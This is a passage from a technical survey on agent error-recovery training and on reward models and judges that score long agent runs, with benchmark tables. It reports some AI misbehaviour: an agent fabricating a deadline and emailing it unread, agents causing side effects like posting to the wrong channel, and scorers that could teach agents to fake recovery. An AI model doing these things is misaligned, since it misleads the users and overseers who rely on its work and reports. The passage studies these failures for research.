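The student in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, already fine-tuned on 2,000 runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert. The scores are on SWE-bench Verified.

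| Further training data | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0 |
| Corrections and expert runs, student's turns not masked | 31.8 |
| Corrections and expert runs, repetitive runs kept | 36.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the model trained on the mixture of 1,922 runs and one trained on 2,000 expert runs. The model trained on the mixture resolved 23 more issues, a gain of 4.6 percentage points, which is well above the 1.4-point spread that Slinko and colleagues saw between models trained on identical data. Comparing results across papers is riskier. Lauffer and colleagues found that SWE-smith-LM-32B resolved 36.4% of the issues, while its creators had reported 40.2%.

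Removing the mask eliminated nearly all of the improvement. The mask mattered much more here than in STeP, perhaps because the student's part can be 30 turns long instead of a single wrong click. Training the 32-billion-parameter student only on its own successful runs also made it much worse. A 7-billion-parameter student, however, improved from 13.3% to 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of issues, with or without the mask.

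Some runs that pass the tests are still poor training data because they contain long loops, usually of a model reading a file in small pieces. The researchers drop a run if it repeats an identical action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row. For the larger student, this removed 45 runs, or 3.6% of the corrections, yet keeping them lowered the score by 3.6 points. That effect is surprisingly large, since the mask already hides the student's share of any loop, and the experiment would be worth repeating.

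The switching point seems to matter little. Lauffer and colleagues trained on equal numbers of corrections with early, middle and late switches, and the models resolved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the issues. The gap between early and late is eight issues out of 500. Because the switch is random, the student may not have made a mistake before the expert took over. Once the expert is in control, each turn takes the run further from what the student would have done. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method has no equivalent of DAgger's guarantee.

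### Alternating turn by turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, a random draw determines whether the teacher or the student acts. The teacher supplies an action either way, and that action becomes the training target. The student's actions stay in the history but are never targets, so the researchers don't have to decide separately what to mask.

The teacher takes every turn in the first round, 80% of them in the second and 60% in the remaining three, although the theory behind DAgger requires the teacher's share to fall toward zero. At 60%, the student's uninterrupted stretches last 1.7 turns on average, and it has only a 6% chance of controlling any given three turns in a row. Its mistakes therefore have little time to grow before the teacher can step in. Each round covers 512 tasks, and the researchers update the same student on the new batch instead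 of retraining on everything collected so far. They drop runs that don't end in a valid patch, but the patch doesn't have to pass the tests.

In a single-handover variant, the student takes the first 0 to 40 turns and the teacher completes the run. Longer student stretches are more likely in later rounds. This resembles on-policy expert corrections, except that the teacher also supplies targets for the student's turns.

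The students were two Qwen3 models, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. The table gives the share of issues resolved on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Training method | 4B student (%) | 8B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
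| Single handover | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Alternating turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student takes every turn, and training brings its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Many commercial models can't serve as the teacher because they don't provide these probabilities. Alternating turns between the student and teacher requires only the teacher's text, and it beat distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 17 or 18 issues, with a similar number of runs.

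The other baselines are weaker. GRPO trained on only 293 tasks. SFT had 684 runs, while the alternating method started from up to 2,560, so part of the alternating method's lead in the table may reflect the amount of data. When Li and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples, using the smaller student and 100 of the test tasks, alternating turns reached 26%, while SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. The student's divergence from its teacher rose again during SFT but stayed near 0.10 with both mixing methods.

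Alternating turns did better than the single handover at both sizes, which is weak evidence against the idea that students need practice with long-standing mistakes. Perhaps frequent help from the teacher keeps more of each run worth learning from. But SWE-bench doesn't measure recovery separately, so these results don't show which method teaches recovery better.

### Handing over when the student is struggling

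A teacher can also wait to intervene until the student shows signs of trouble. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (SeerRay Team, 2026) describes training an agent that operates phones this way. A teacher model scores each of the student's steps and writes a reason for the score. If the score stays below a threshold for several steps in a row, the teacher takes over for a limited number of steps, brings the run back to a workable path and returns control to the student. One run can therefore contain a mistake, an explanation of it, a repair and the student's next steps.

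The wait makes these examples more realistic than immediate corrections, because the student has had time to make things worse. But the method only catches errors that a teacher can recognise from the screen and the history. An agent that misreads a list and orders nine trophies could keep getting good scores for competent clicks.

Human annotators also correct some of the failures. They replay a failed run, find the first important error, and write the right action with a short reason for it. The wrong action stays in the history so that later demonstrations can start from the state it led to.

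The finished model, built on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, completed 78.9% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a benchmark that uses simulated phones, and 72.0% of the team's own set of 100 tasks on real phones. The takeovers' contribution to these results is unknown because the main experiments include no model trained without them, and training also used about 120,000 trajectories and two stages of reinforcement learning.

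When every attempt gets a score, researchers can choose the worst states directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Cov*, trained models to write programs that test chip designs. The student writes several drafts, and a simulator measures how much of the design each one exercises. A teacher then produces rewrites of the worst draft, and the researchers keep the one that improves coverage most, if the gain meets a set minimum. In later stages the student writes the repairs as well. A 4-billion-parameter student reached a pass rate of 69.2%, 5.3 points above its teacher. Recovery is much easier here than on a desktop, though, because a bad draft has no lasting effects and the model can write a new file.

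### Testing recovery on real failures

CUA-Recovery measures recovery directly by giving agents a run that has already gone wrong. Hu and colleagues built it from MyPCBench, a set of tasks on a fictional office manager's computer with up to 17 applications. They joined these tasks into longer workflows in which the result of one task feeds into the next, so a wrong figure can carry into later tasks. They recorded the correct value at every step, which lets a program find the first step where a failed run got a different value. Of the 477 workflows, 377 were for training and 100 for testing.

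The 619 failed runs described earlier come from the test workflows. Experts repaired any unrelated mistakes that came before the root cause, so each history contains only one error. The researchers then replayed each run to the root cause and to points 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps after it, leaving out any point that was past the end of the run or came after the error had become explicit. This produced 2,250 starting states, falling from 602 at the root cause to 231 at 25 steps after it. The median error takes 17 steps to become apparent, so many of these histories still look normal.

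Each agent resumed its own failed attempts three times, with up to 100 more steps. It was given the history but no warning. A language model judged whether the agent recognised a problem in the earlier work. The ranges below cover the six takeover points. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three runs.

| Agent | Test states | Noticed the error (%) | Pass@3 after takeover (%) | Pass@3 on MyPCBench from a clean start (%) |
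|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3 | 18.9–25.5 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0 | 0.0–7.7 | 68.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5 | 7.4–23.1 | 66.9 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7 | 2.3–6.4 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14.3–25.8 | 0.0–1.2 | 9.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1 | 0.0–0.9 | 5.1 |

Developers have since released stronger models. The table is also a poor way to rank these six agents, because each was tested on its own failures, and a strong agent's failures are probably the hard cases. That may be why Kimi-K3 noticed fewer of its errors than OpenCUA-72B, even though Kimi-K3 does well from a clean start and OpenCUA-72B does badly.

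Several features of the test push the scores down. Some states may be impossible to fix, because the rules for selecting them cover timing and accurate replay, not whether a fix is still possible. In one case, GPT 5.5 was supposed to summarise a project document, but it never opened the document, made up a deadline of June 26 and emailed the result to a colleague. An agent that takes over after that can apologise but can't unsend the email. The judge of task completion was also strict. In a check on 80 tasks, it failed five of the 20 that people had passed and passed none that people had failed.

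### Noticing an error and repairing it

Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the error most often, in 44.0% of cases five steps after the mistake, but completed none of those tasks. On average across the six agents, 15.6% of runs passed the final verifier when the agent noticed the error, compared with 12.2% when it didn't. Every agent passed more often when it noticed the error, but by no more than 6.3 percentage points. Hu and colleagues report that agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

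The comparison probably understates how much noticing the mistake helps. The judge reads only the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the takeover, so an agent that finds and fixes the mistake ten steps later counts as unaware. The pass rates also can't be compared with Pass@3. One agent's runs passed more than 31% of the time in both groups, which would be impossible if the verifier applied the same standard as the judge behind the 25.5% maximum.

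An earlier benchmark, from *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shows the difference between detecting an error and repairing it more clearly. It tested agents on 1,216 cases with shorter desktop tasks, at most five steps after the mistake. GPT 5.1 detected 33.9% of the errors. Paired with Jedi-7B, a model that specialises in finding the right place to click, it detected almost the same share, 34.6%, but its success rate one step after the mistake rose from 16.5% to 44.2%. In many of these cases, GPT 5.1 evidently chose the right repair but couldn't carry it out alone.

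In Bu and colleagues' test, every agent had a lower success rate when the takeover came five steps after the mistake than when it came one step after. For example, GPT 5.1 fell from 16.5% to 11.2%, and Qwen3-VL-Plus from 46.1% to 33.5%.

The CUA-Recovery results are less clear at longer delays. When the delay grew from 20 to 25 steps, GPT 5.5 detected more errors (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the damage becomes easier to see as it spreads, but the screenshot that would explain it is no longer among the 20 available to the agent. This is plausible, but GPT 5.5 contributed only 69 states across all six delays, or fewer than 12 per delay on average, so one or two tasks could account for the drop. Each delay also has a different selection of failures, because errors that become visible early are missing from the longer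 delays.

### From failed runs to training examples

The same pipeline, which Hu and colleagues call ReRail, also produces training data. It collects failed runs by all six agents on the 377 training workflows, finds the root cause of each failure, repairs unrelated earlier mistakes and replays each run to the same six points. The pipeline then gives an agent hints to help it complete the task from there, because an unaided agent would rarely succeed.

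Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model that will later be trained, makes the attempts. The first hint identifies the step that went wrong. If eight attempts fail, a second hint adds the observation that conflicts with that step. After eight more failures, a third also identifies the data affected. In the Sweetgreen run, the first hint might be that step 3 was wrong, the second might add that the order history never opened, and the third might add which basket items were guessed. If the model fails all 24 times, a teacher model gets one attempt with the fullest hint.

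The pipeline keeps the first continuation that the final verifier accepts, then deletes the hint and any information in the continuation that could only have come from it. The student trains only on the continuation, with the faulty history kept as input but masked from the loss. Because every repair ran in the real environment after the mistake, the records can't contain the false histories that can arise when Agent-R joins two runs.

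The result is 8,577 recoveries, averaging 60 steps. About two-thirds of the recoveries involve more than one application. The errors come from six agents, so only some are the student's own, but the student wrote most of the repairs. The teacher made about 3,350 attempts, so it can have written at most 39% of the examples. Repair is hard, since in about 3,350 states the base model failed 24 times in a row even with hints about where the mistake was.

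If deleting the hint removes the only evidence of a mistake from the history, the student learns to flag errors without evidence. Every training example also contains an error, so the student might learn to flag one everywhere. Hu and colleagues measure awareness only on histories that contain a mistake, so a model that flagged an error in every run would get a perfect score.

### What recovery training changed

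Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on these recoveries for one pass and called the result ReRail-35B-A3B. As a control, they trained the same base model on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows. The first three score columns are averages over takeovers from the base model's own failures. The rubric score gives partial credit for the requirements a run meets. Odysseys is a set of 200 tasks on live websites, outside the training environment.

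| Training data | Noticed the error (%) | Rubric score (%) | Pass@3 after takeover (%) | Clean-start Pass@3, MyPCBench (%) | Clean-start Pass@3, Odysseys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successful runs | 23.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| Recoveries | 35.2 | 16.1 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

Training on recoveries raised awareness by 15.3 points, compared with 3.7 for training on successful runs. The clean-start results also weaken the concern about false alarms, since an agent that kept stopping to fix imaginary mistakes would be unlikely to complete more tasks.

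The trained model still rarely recovers completely. On the base model's failures, it completed 4.7% of tasks when it took over right at the mistake, 1.8% when it took over 15 steps later, and none at 20 or 25 steps. Even then, it detected more errors and met more of the requirements than the base model. At 25 steps, its rubric score was 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for the base model.

Oddly, training on recoveries improved performance on fresh tasks far more than complete recovery. One likely reason is that the takeover test uses long workflows and mistakes that the base model had already failed to fix, while a fresh run on MyPCBench is shorter and contains many errors that are easier to catch. The model may also have benefited from training on workflows made up of MyPCBench tasks. But the control model had the same advantage and improved much less, and Odysseys does not overlap with the training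 workflows in this way.

The control does not rule out that part of the advantage comes from training on text closer to the student's own style, instead of from the mistakes and repairs. The base model wrote most of the recoveries itself, with the help of hints. But it seldom completes even a single MyPCBench task unaided, so many of the successful runs of longer workflows may come from stronger agents with a different style.

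ReRail-35B-A3B also did well on other agents' failures. Taking over right at the mistake, it completed 16.6% of the tasks Kimi-K3 had failed, while Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. On EvoCUA-32B's failures, ReRail-35B-A3B completed 12.7% and EvoCUA-32B completed 6.4%. ReRail-35B-A3B stayed ahead of Kimi-K3 when taking over up to 10 steps after the mistake, and ahead of EvoCUA-32B up to 15 steps after. At 20 steps, both agents did better than ReRail-35B-A3B on their own failures.

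A much weaker model can beat Kimi-K3 on Kimi-K3's own failures, but training may not be the only reason. Kimi-K3 had already gone wrong on each of these tasks and may be inclined to repeat the same misjudgement, while a different model has different tendencies. Hu and colleagues tested only the trained Qwen model. Running the untrained one on the same states would show how much of the advantage comes from simply switching models.

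### Human errors, agent errors and the right amount of correction

Bu and colleagues built their training data from shorter tasks, using a method called RoTS that grows a tree of runs for each task. It starts with four attempts and expands the tree for 32 rounds. In each round, it continues from one point on a successful run and one point on a failed run, if both exist.

On successful runs, the aim is to find new mistakes, so the method looks for states where the agent is likely to slip. It samples several possible next actions at each state $i$, and a critic model estimates the share $r_i$ that are correct. The method then picks the state with the highest score:

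$$f_i = (1 - r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{p(i)} + 1)}{V_i + 1}}$$

$V_i$ is the number of times the method has expanded that state, $V_{p(i)}$ is the same count for the state before it, and $c$ sets how strongly the method favours rarely expanded states. The method therefore chooses a state where the agent gets 30% of its next actions right over one where it gets 90% right, until the method has expanded the first state many times.

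To repair a failed run, one model compares it with neighbouring branches, proposes where it went wrong and writes advice. Another model then continues from that point with the advice. As in ReRail, this help makes a successful repair more likely. Critics then remove incorrect steps, and the student trains on each remaining step separately, with the preceding history used only as input.

The errors are real ones made by other agents (OpenCUA-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-Plus), not by the students, which are versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Bu and colleagues compared them with human errors from AgentNet, the set of human demonstrations described earlier. Each model below is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on 100,000 steps. The mixed sets contain 90,000 ordinary steps and 10,000 in which the agent reflects on an error. OSWorld is a general benchmark of desktop tasks.

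| Ordinary steps | Reflection on errors | Noticed the error (%) | Success after an error (%) | OSWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 15.6 | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| Human | Human errors | 17.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Human | Agent errors | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Agent | Agent errors | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 |

Replacing a tenth of the data raised success after an error from 11.5% to 19.5%. This is the most direct evidence that the source of the mistakes matters, since the amount of data and the ordinary steps stayed the same. However, the reflections also differ in timing. AgentNet's compare the screen just before and after a step, so they deal with mistakes that show immediately, while RoTS can return to a mistake several steps later. The test also consists of errors made by agents, which favours training on such errors.

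With the dataset fixed at 100,000 steps, success on OSWorld peaked at 21.4% when reflection made up 10% of the data. At 30% reflection, success fell to 14.8%, below the result with none. Bu and colleagues attribute the drop to ineffective reflection, and they saw even their final models sometimes waste steps by reflecting too much.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with ReRail, where every training example starts from a mistake. Bu and colleagues count single steps, and a ReRail continuation can contain a few repair steps followed by dozens of ordinary ones. Counted by step, ReRail's share of reflection might be close to 10%. Hu and colleagues trained on recoveries alone or on successes alone, so it's still unclear whether a mixture would do better on long tasks.

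## Reward models that score whole trajectories

ReRail could keep only the repairs that worked because Hu and colleagues had recorded the right value at every step, so a program could check each run against them. Most tasks have no such verifier. Each task needs its own, which is hard to write when many outcomes are acceptable. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models judge long desktop runs, gives the examples of spreadsheets whose rows may appear in any order and logos that fit the request without matching a reference image. People can judge such cases, but reading hundreds of steps is slow and expensive.

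The alternative is a scorer, a model that reads the run and scores it. A scorer can be a trajectory-level reward model, trained for this task, or a judge, which is a general language model prompted to judge whether the run succeeded.

Researchers can use a scorer in three ways. They can sample many runs and fine-tune only on those the scorer accepts. They can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. They can also have an agent attempt a task several times and use the attempt with the highest score, which improves results without retraining the agent. This last use only works if the attempts have no lasting effects. An agent that orders food, for example, could place a real order on every attempt.

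The harm from a reward model's error depends on how its scores are used. When they are used to filter training data, accepting a failed trajectory gives the model a failure to imitate, while rejecting a successful one only wastes some computation. In reinforcement learning, low scores also change the model, so rejecting a successful trajectory harms it directly too.

### Two training objectives

One way to train a reward model is regression. Researchers estimate the chance of success, or the expected final reward, from many states $s_i$, and train the model to predict those estimates. The usual loss is the mean squared error:

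$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{V}_\phi(s_i) - V(s_i)\right)^2$$

Here $V(s_i)$ is the estimate, $\hat{V}_\phi(s_i)$ is the reward model's prediction, and $\phi$ denotes its weights. If the model predicts 0.9 for a state with an estimated value of 0.4, the squared error is 0.25.

The other objective uses pairs of runs at the same task $q$, where one run, $\tau^+$, is better than the other, $\tau^-$. The reward model gives each run a score $r_\phi$, and training minimises

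$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(r_\phi(q,\tau^+) - r_\phi(q,\tau^-)\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first run is better. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better run leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The labels only have to identify the better run, so nobody needs to estimate a probability of success.

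The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores for the same task, so adding 10 to every score for one task leaves it unchanged. A model trained with this loss can rank several attempts at a task, but its training doesn't determine which score should count as a success, or whether a 3 on one task is as good as a 3 on another. Regression onto a fixed scale avoids this problem, so it suits filtering better.

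### AgentRM: learning from tree search

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, used regression. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,138 expert runs, a quarter of those available for WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. The resulting agent then explored the remaining tasks by tree search, with no expert involved. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Starting from the task, follow the branches that combine a high estimated value with few earlier visits.
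2. At the end of that path, sample several next actions from the agent and merge any duplicates.
3. From each new state, let the agent continue to the end of the run and record the reward.
4. Update the value of every earlier state on the path.

If a state has value $V$ after $N$ visits and the search adds $k$ new states with values $V_1, \ldots, V_k$, the update is

$$V \leftarrow \frac{N V + \sum_{i=1}^{k} V_i}{N + k}$$

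For example, a state with a value of 0.5 after four visits rises to 0.67 if two new continuations both succeed. After up to 40 rounds per task, the researchers discarded states with few visits and trained the reward model on the rest. The model can score both finished and unfinished runs.

The test covered nine tasks, six of which the reward model had not been trained on. The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct without the fine-tuning on expert runs.

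| How the agent's answer was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| One run, no scorer | 52.7 |
| Best of five, untrained 8B judge | 52.1 |
| Best of five, AgentRM | 61.5 |
| Step-by-step search, AgentRM | 63.3 |

In the step-by-step search, the reward model keeps the five best unfinished runs at each step, and the agent proposes five next actions for each. The judge's result shows that extra attempts help little without a good way to choose among them. On a set of planning puzzles, however, best-of-five selection with AgentRM lowered the score from 37.7 to 33.3.

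The same reward model also worked with agents whose runs it had not been trained on. It raised the average score of Llama-3-70B from 62.4 to 74.9, and that of AgentGen, a weaker fine-tuned agent, from 38.6 to 44.4. Llama-3-70B probably gained more because more of its five attempts were good. The reward model may transfer to other agents partly because best-of-five selection compares finished runs. The value of an unfinished run would depend on which agent continues it.

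Xia and colleagues argue that training a reward model is more robust than fine-tuning the agent, because fine-tuning makes particular strings of words more likely, whereas a reward model only has to predict a number. They tested this by slightly changing ALFWorld's commands, such as from "clean X with Y" to "clean X using Y". The change cut the success rate of AgentGym, an agent fine-tuned on ALFWorld, from 61.9% to 29.1%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct guided by AgentRM stayed at 54.5%, although the reward model had been trained on ALFWorld runs with the old wording. However, using the reward model requires the agent to make several attempts at every task.

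### AutoTraj: pairing flawed runs with repaired ones

Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, trained a pairwise reward model as part of a method called AutoTraj. Their agent answers maths and factual questions using a code interpreter and a search engine. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted 10,000 questions twice each and got 8,413 of the 20,000 answers right. The runs with right answers then received a quality score:

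$$S = 0.4\,S_{\text{conf}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{len}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{rep}}$$

Each component lies between 0 and 1. $S_{\text{len}}$ is highest for runs about as short as the shortest correct attempt, and $S_{\text{rep}}$ falls when the run repeats phrases. $S_{\text{conf}}$ is 0 if the run contains a word that suggests doubt, such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck", and 1 otherwise.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then rewrote the runs that had wrong answers or low quality. A rewrite counted as a repair if it scored above 0.86. The model repaired 7,178 of 14,062 runs, and each repair gave one training pair, with the repaired run as the better one. The original answer was wrong in 79% of the pairs, and in the rest it was right but the run had scored poorly.

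These repairs replace the flawed run with a rewritten one, whereas the corrected trajectories in STeP and ReRail keep the mistake in the history for the agent to notice and fix. The quality score discourages recovery, because a run that contains the word "recheck" can score at most 0.6 and so can never be the preferred run in a pair. This cap keeps answers short and may be harmless for questions that need no more than three tool calls. On a long desktop task, where errors can stay hidden for many steps, a reward model that penalises checking would train the agent not to look for them.

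Gong and colleagues add this score to the reinforcement learning reward only when the answer is at least partly right and the score is above zero, although the pairwise loss gives zero no special meaning. Adding it raised the average over nine benchmarks from 30.3 to 34.4. Nearly three-quarters of that gain comes from solving eight more problems (ten instead of two) across two 30-problem competition-maths tests, which is weak evidence for the reward model.

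### How often scorers are right

Three benchmarks measure the accuracy of scorers. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, in which a scorer chooses the better of two runs. In *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), scorers judge whether desktop runs succeeded and whether individual steps were right. AgentHorizon contains much longer desktop recordings. Random guessing would score about 50% on each benchmark.

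| Benchmark | Material | Best single scorer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-RewardBench | 1,171 pairs of runs | Qwen-Plus | 70.0 |
| CUARewardBench, whole runs | 272 runs of under 25 steps | GLM-4.5V | 82.0 |
| CUARewardBench, steps | 346 steps | GLM-4.5V | 67.9 |
| AgentHorizon, hard cases | 528 cases, median 122 steps | GPT 5.5 | 80.9 |
| AgentHorizon, easier cases | 683 cases, median 118 steps | Qwen 3.6 27B | 96.0 |

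The runs in Plan-RewardBench come from agents that call text-based tools. About 70% are ordinary attempts, and the rest contain deliberate defects. Three models graded each run from 1 to 5, and Wang, Hu and colleagues paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones of similar length. In an audit of 291 pairs, two people chose the same run far more often than chance would predict, with kappa values between 0.71 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These values measure people's agreement with one another, not with the benchmark's labels.

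Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a trained reward model, scored 69.2%, almost as high as the best judge. On pairs that test recovery from tool errors, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series scored highest, at 75.4%, compared with 69.4% for GPT-5. A small specialised model may do so well here because the error messages in these runs are explicit.

CUARewardBench uses human labels for runs by seven agents on OSWorld, with 139 successes and 133 failures. Runs with harmful side effects counted as failures. One reward model it tested had been trained on 860 runs of just 43 tasks in Chrome. That model classified 54.8% of the benchmark's runs correctly, compared with 59.6% for its base model given the same prompt, and it recognised only a fifth of the successes. Training on such a narrow set of tasks evidently did not carry over to judging runs in other software.

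The Youtu-Agent Team got more reliable verdicts by combining three votes, two from GLM-4.5V with different prompts and one from Qwen2.5VL-32B, and accepting only unanimous decisions. Of the runs this ensemble judged successful, 89.8% were successful. But its published rates imply that it gave no verdict on 94 of the 272 runs. If those are mostly the difficult runs, a training set filtered this way will lack the examples an agent most needs.

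### Two nearly identical tasks

The failures in AgentHorizon are competent runs that carry out a slightly different request. Professional annotators wrote two instructions that differed in an important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each one. Lù and colleagues created the failures by pairing each recording with the other instruction. In one case, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon. They complete the remaining steps, including recolouring the shape and exporting the file, without trouble.

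Reviewers confirmed that all 850 of these mismatched pairs were failures. They kept only 523 of the 850 matching pairs as successes and dropped the rest because they had doubts they couldn't resolve. So even people had trouble confirming that a long recording met every requirement.

Three open models then judged most of the cases eight times each. The 528 cases with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24 became the hard set. The accuracy figures are balanced, meaning they average the accuracy on successes and on failures. On the hard set, GPT 5.5 recognised 71.8% of the successes and 90.0% of the failures.

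With the instruction removed, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 519 of 524 runs. Failed runs look as complete as successful ones without it, so a scorer can't rely on a general impression of competence.

The software around a judge can matter as much as the model. Letting the judge choose which screenshots to open helped some models and hurt others. GPT 5.5's score rose from 68.6% to 80.9% when it worked as an agent with tools instead of receiving the whole run at once. Qwen 3.6 27B's score fell from 77.6% to 70.4% with one set of tools and to 51.2%, close to guessing, with another.

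### Runs that mislead scorers

Near misses are the hardest cases in AgentHorizon. A single wrong detail among 120 steps is easy to overlook. The number of steps explains little of the difficulty, since Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% on the hard set and 96.0% on the easier set, even though the two have almost the same median length.

Judges also have trouble with unwanted side effects. In one case, an agent sent a message to a company's all-staff channel when it belonged elsewhere, and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run because the requested work was done. GPT 5.5 correctly identified only 24.1% of side effects in the full benchmark, compared with more than 70% of other kinds of failure, but this measure requires the judge to name the right kind of failure as well as reject the run. The hard set contains 107 side effects, and GPT 5.5 accepted only about 30 failures of any kind there, so it must have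 rejected at least about 77 of the runs with side effects. It usually noticed that something was wrong but described the problem differently.

Wang, Hu and colleagues found that some scorers gave higher scores to runs that completed the user's original plan, even though the user had since changed the request. Others rated runs with unnecessary tool calls above direct answers. Scorers also often gave credit for retrying after an error, even when the agent only repeated the call that had just failed. Reinforcement learning with such a scorer could teach an agent to look as if it were recovering from errors without actually doing so.

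In their results, accuracy also fell sharply on long inputs, and several scorers did worse than chance beyond 32,000 tokens. That result can only come from a few pairs, because the longest single run in the benchmark has fewer than 30,000 tokens. Accuracy fell more steeply for judges that compare two runs at once than for reward models that score one run at a time, possibly because the judges have to read both runs.

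The Youtu-Agent Team examined 53 errors by GLM-4.5V. In 16 of them, the model had misread a screenshot, for example by missing that the agent had left the last few characters of a line without strikethrough. In another 19, it had the right information but reasoned badly. In one case, it correctly concluded that the agent had changed the decimal separator to a comma, but further reasoning led it to reject that conclusion.

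AgentHorizon's failures are all completed by people, so they include no loops, crashes or gradual drift, which are common in real agents and often easier to spot. Judges therefore probably score lower on its hard cases than they would on a typical batch of agent runs.

### Filtering when successes are rare

A scorer with good accuracy can still produce a poor training set. Suppose that an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its runs, and that the judge accepts a share $a$ of the successes and a share $b$ of the failures. The share of accepted runs that are correct is

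$$\frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}$$

Take a judge that accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and have it filter 1,000 runs:

| Agent's success rate | Successes kept | Failures kept | Correct share of the kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 30% | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 5% | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The judge is equally good in each row, but an agent with a 5% success rate fails so often that a fifth of its failures outnumber all its successes. The judge could accept only about one in 190 of that agent's failures if the resulting set is to be 90% correct.

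A reward model's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, so published figures may not apply to other agents. With the stricter prompt, GLM-4.5V had a precision of 82.9% on CUARewardBench, where about half of the runs are successes. It accepted 77.0% of successes and 16.5% of failures. At the same rates, its precision would be 67% for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time and 20% for one that succeeds 5% of the time. The actual precision could be higher, because a weak agent's failures may be more obvious.

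Judges with nearly the same balanced accuracy can also make very different errors. On AgentHorizon's hard cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro working with tools scored 77.7% and Qwen 3.6 27B reading the run directly scored 77.6%. But Gemini accepted 65.6% of successes and 10.3% of failures, while Qwen accepted 93.8% and 38.5%. If an agent succeeded on 30% of such tasks, 73% of the runs Gemini accepted would be successes, compared with 51% for Qwen. Gemini would be the better filter, even though it rejects about a third of successful runs.

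Success rates are especially low in recovery data. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B resumed its own failed runs, it completed at most 1.2% of the tasks, even with three attempts. At a success rate of 1%, only about 4% of the trajectories accepted by the judge in the table would be correct. Hints that raise the success rate, as in ReRail, therefore produce more repairs and make filtering easier.

Some failures in the training set may be tolerable, since Slinko and colleagues improved a model a lot by training it on failed runs alone. But they chose those runs at random, whereas failures that pass a judge look like successes, so training on them could make an agent better at producing convincing mistakes.

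### What the scorer can see

Strong agents often work from the command line, which may leave a judge few or no screenshots to assess. Hu and colleagues also gave their judge terminal output, tool responses and a log of actions. In their evaluation, GPT 5.5 scored 85.0% on the 184 tasks of MyPCBench, compared with an official result of 45.1%. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had used a single Gemini model as the judge.

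Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to what the judge could see, but the two figures also use different measures. Theirs is Pass@3, which allows three attempts, and the official one is called Perfect Pass. If Perfect Pass counts one attempt per task, and each attempt had an independent 45.1% chance of success, Pass@3 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.451)^3 \approx 83.5\%$$

That would account for almost the entire gap. But three attempts would probably help less than this, because real attempts at the same task aren't independent, and the agent tends to fail a hard task every time. The judges also differed in other ways. Hu and colleagues used a GPT model, and their prompt accepts the right result even if the agent didn't use the application named in the grading criterion. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from terminal output.

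AgentHorizon offers a cleaner test because Lù and colleagues kept the tasks the same and removed parts of the evidence. Balanced accuracy was 57.7% with the instruction and action log but no screenshots, and 49.1%, no better than guessing, with the instruction and only the final screenshot. Many of the decisive details were evidently no longer on screen at the end.

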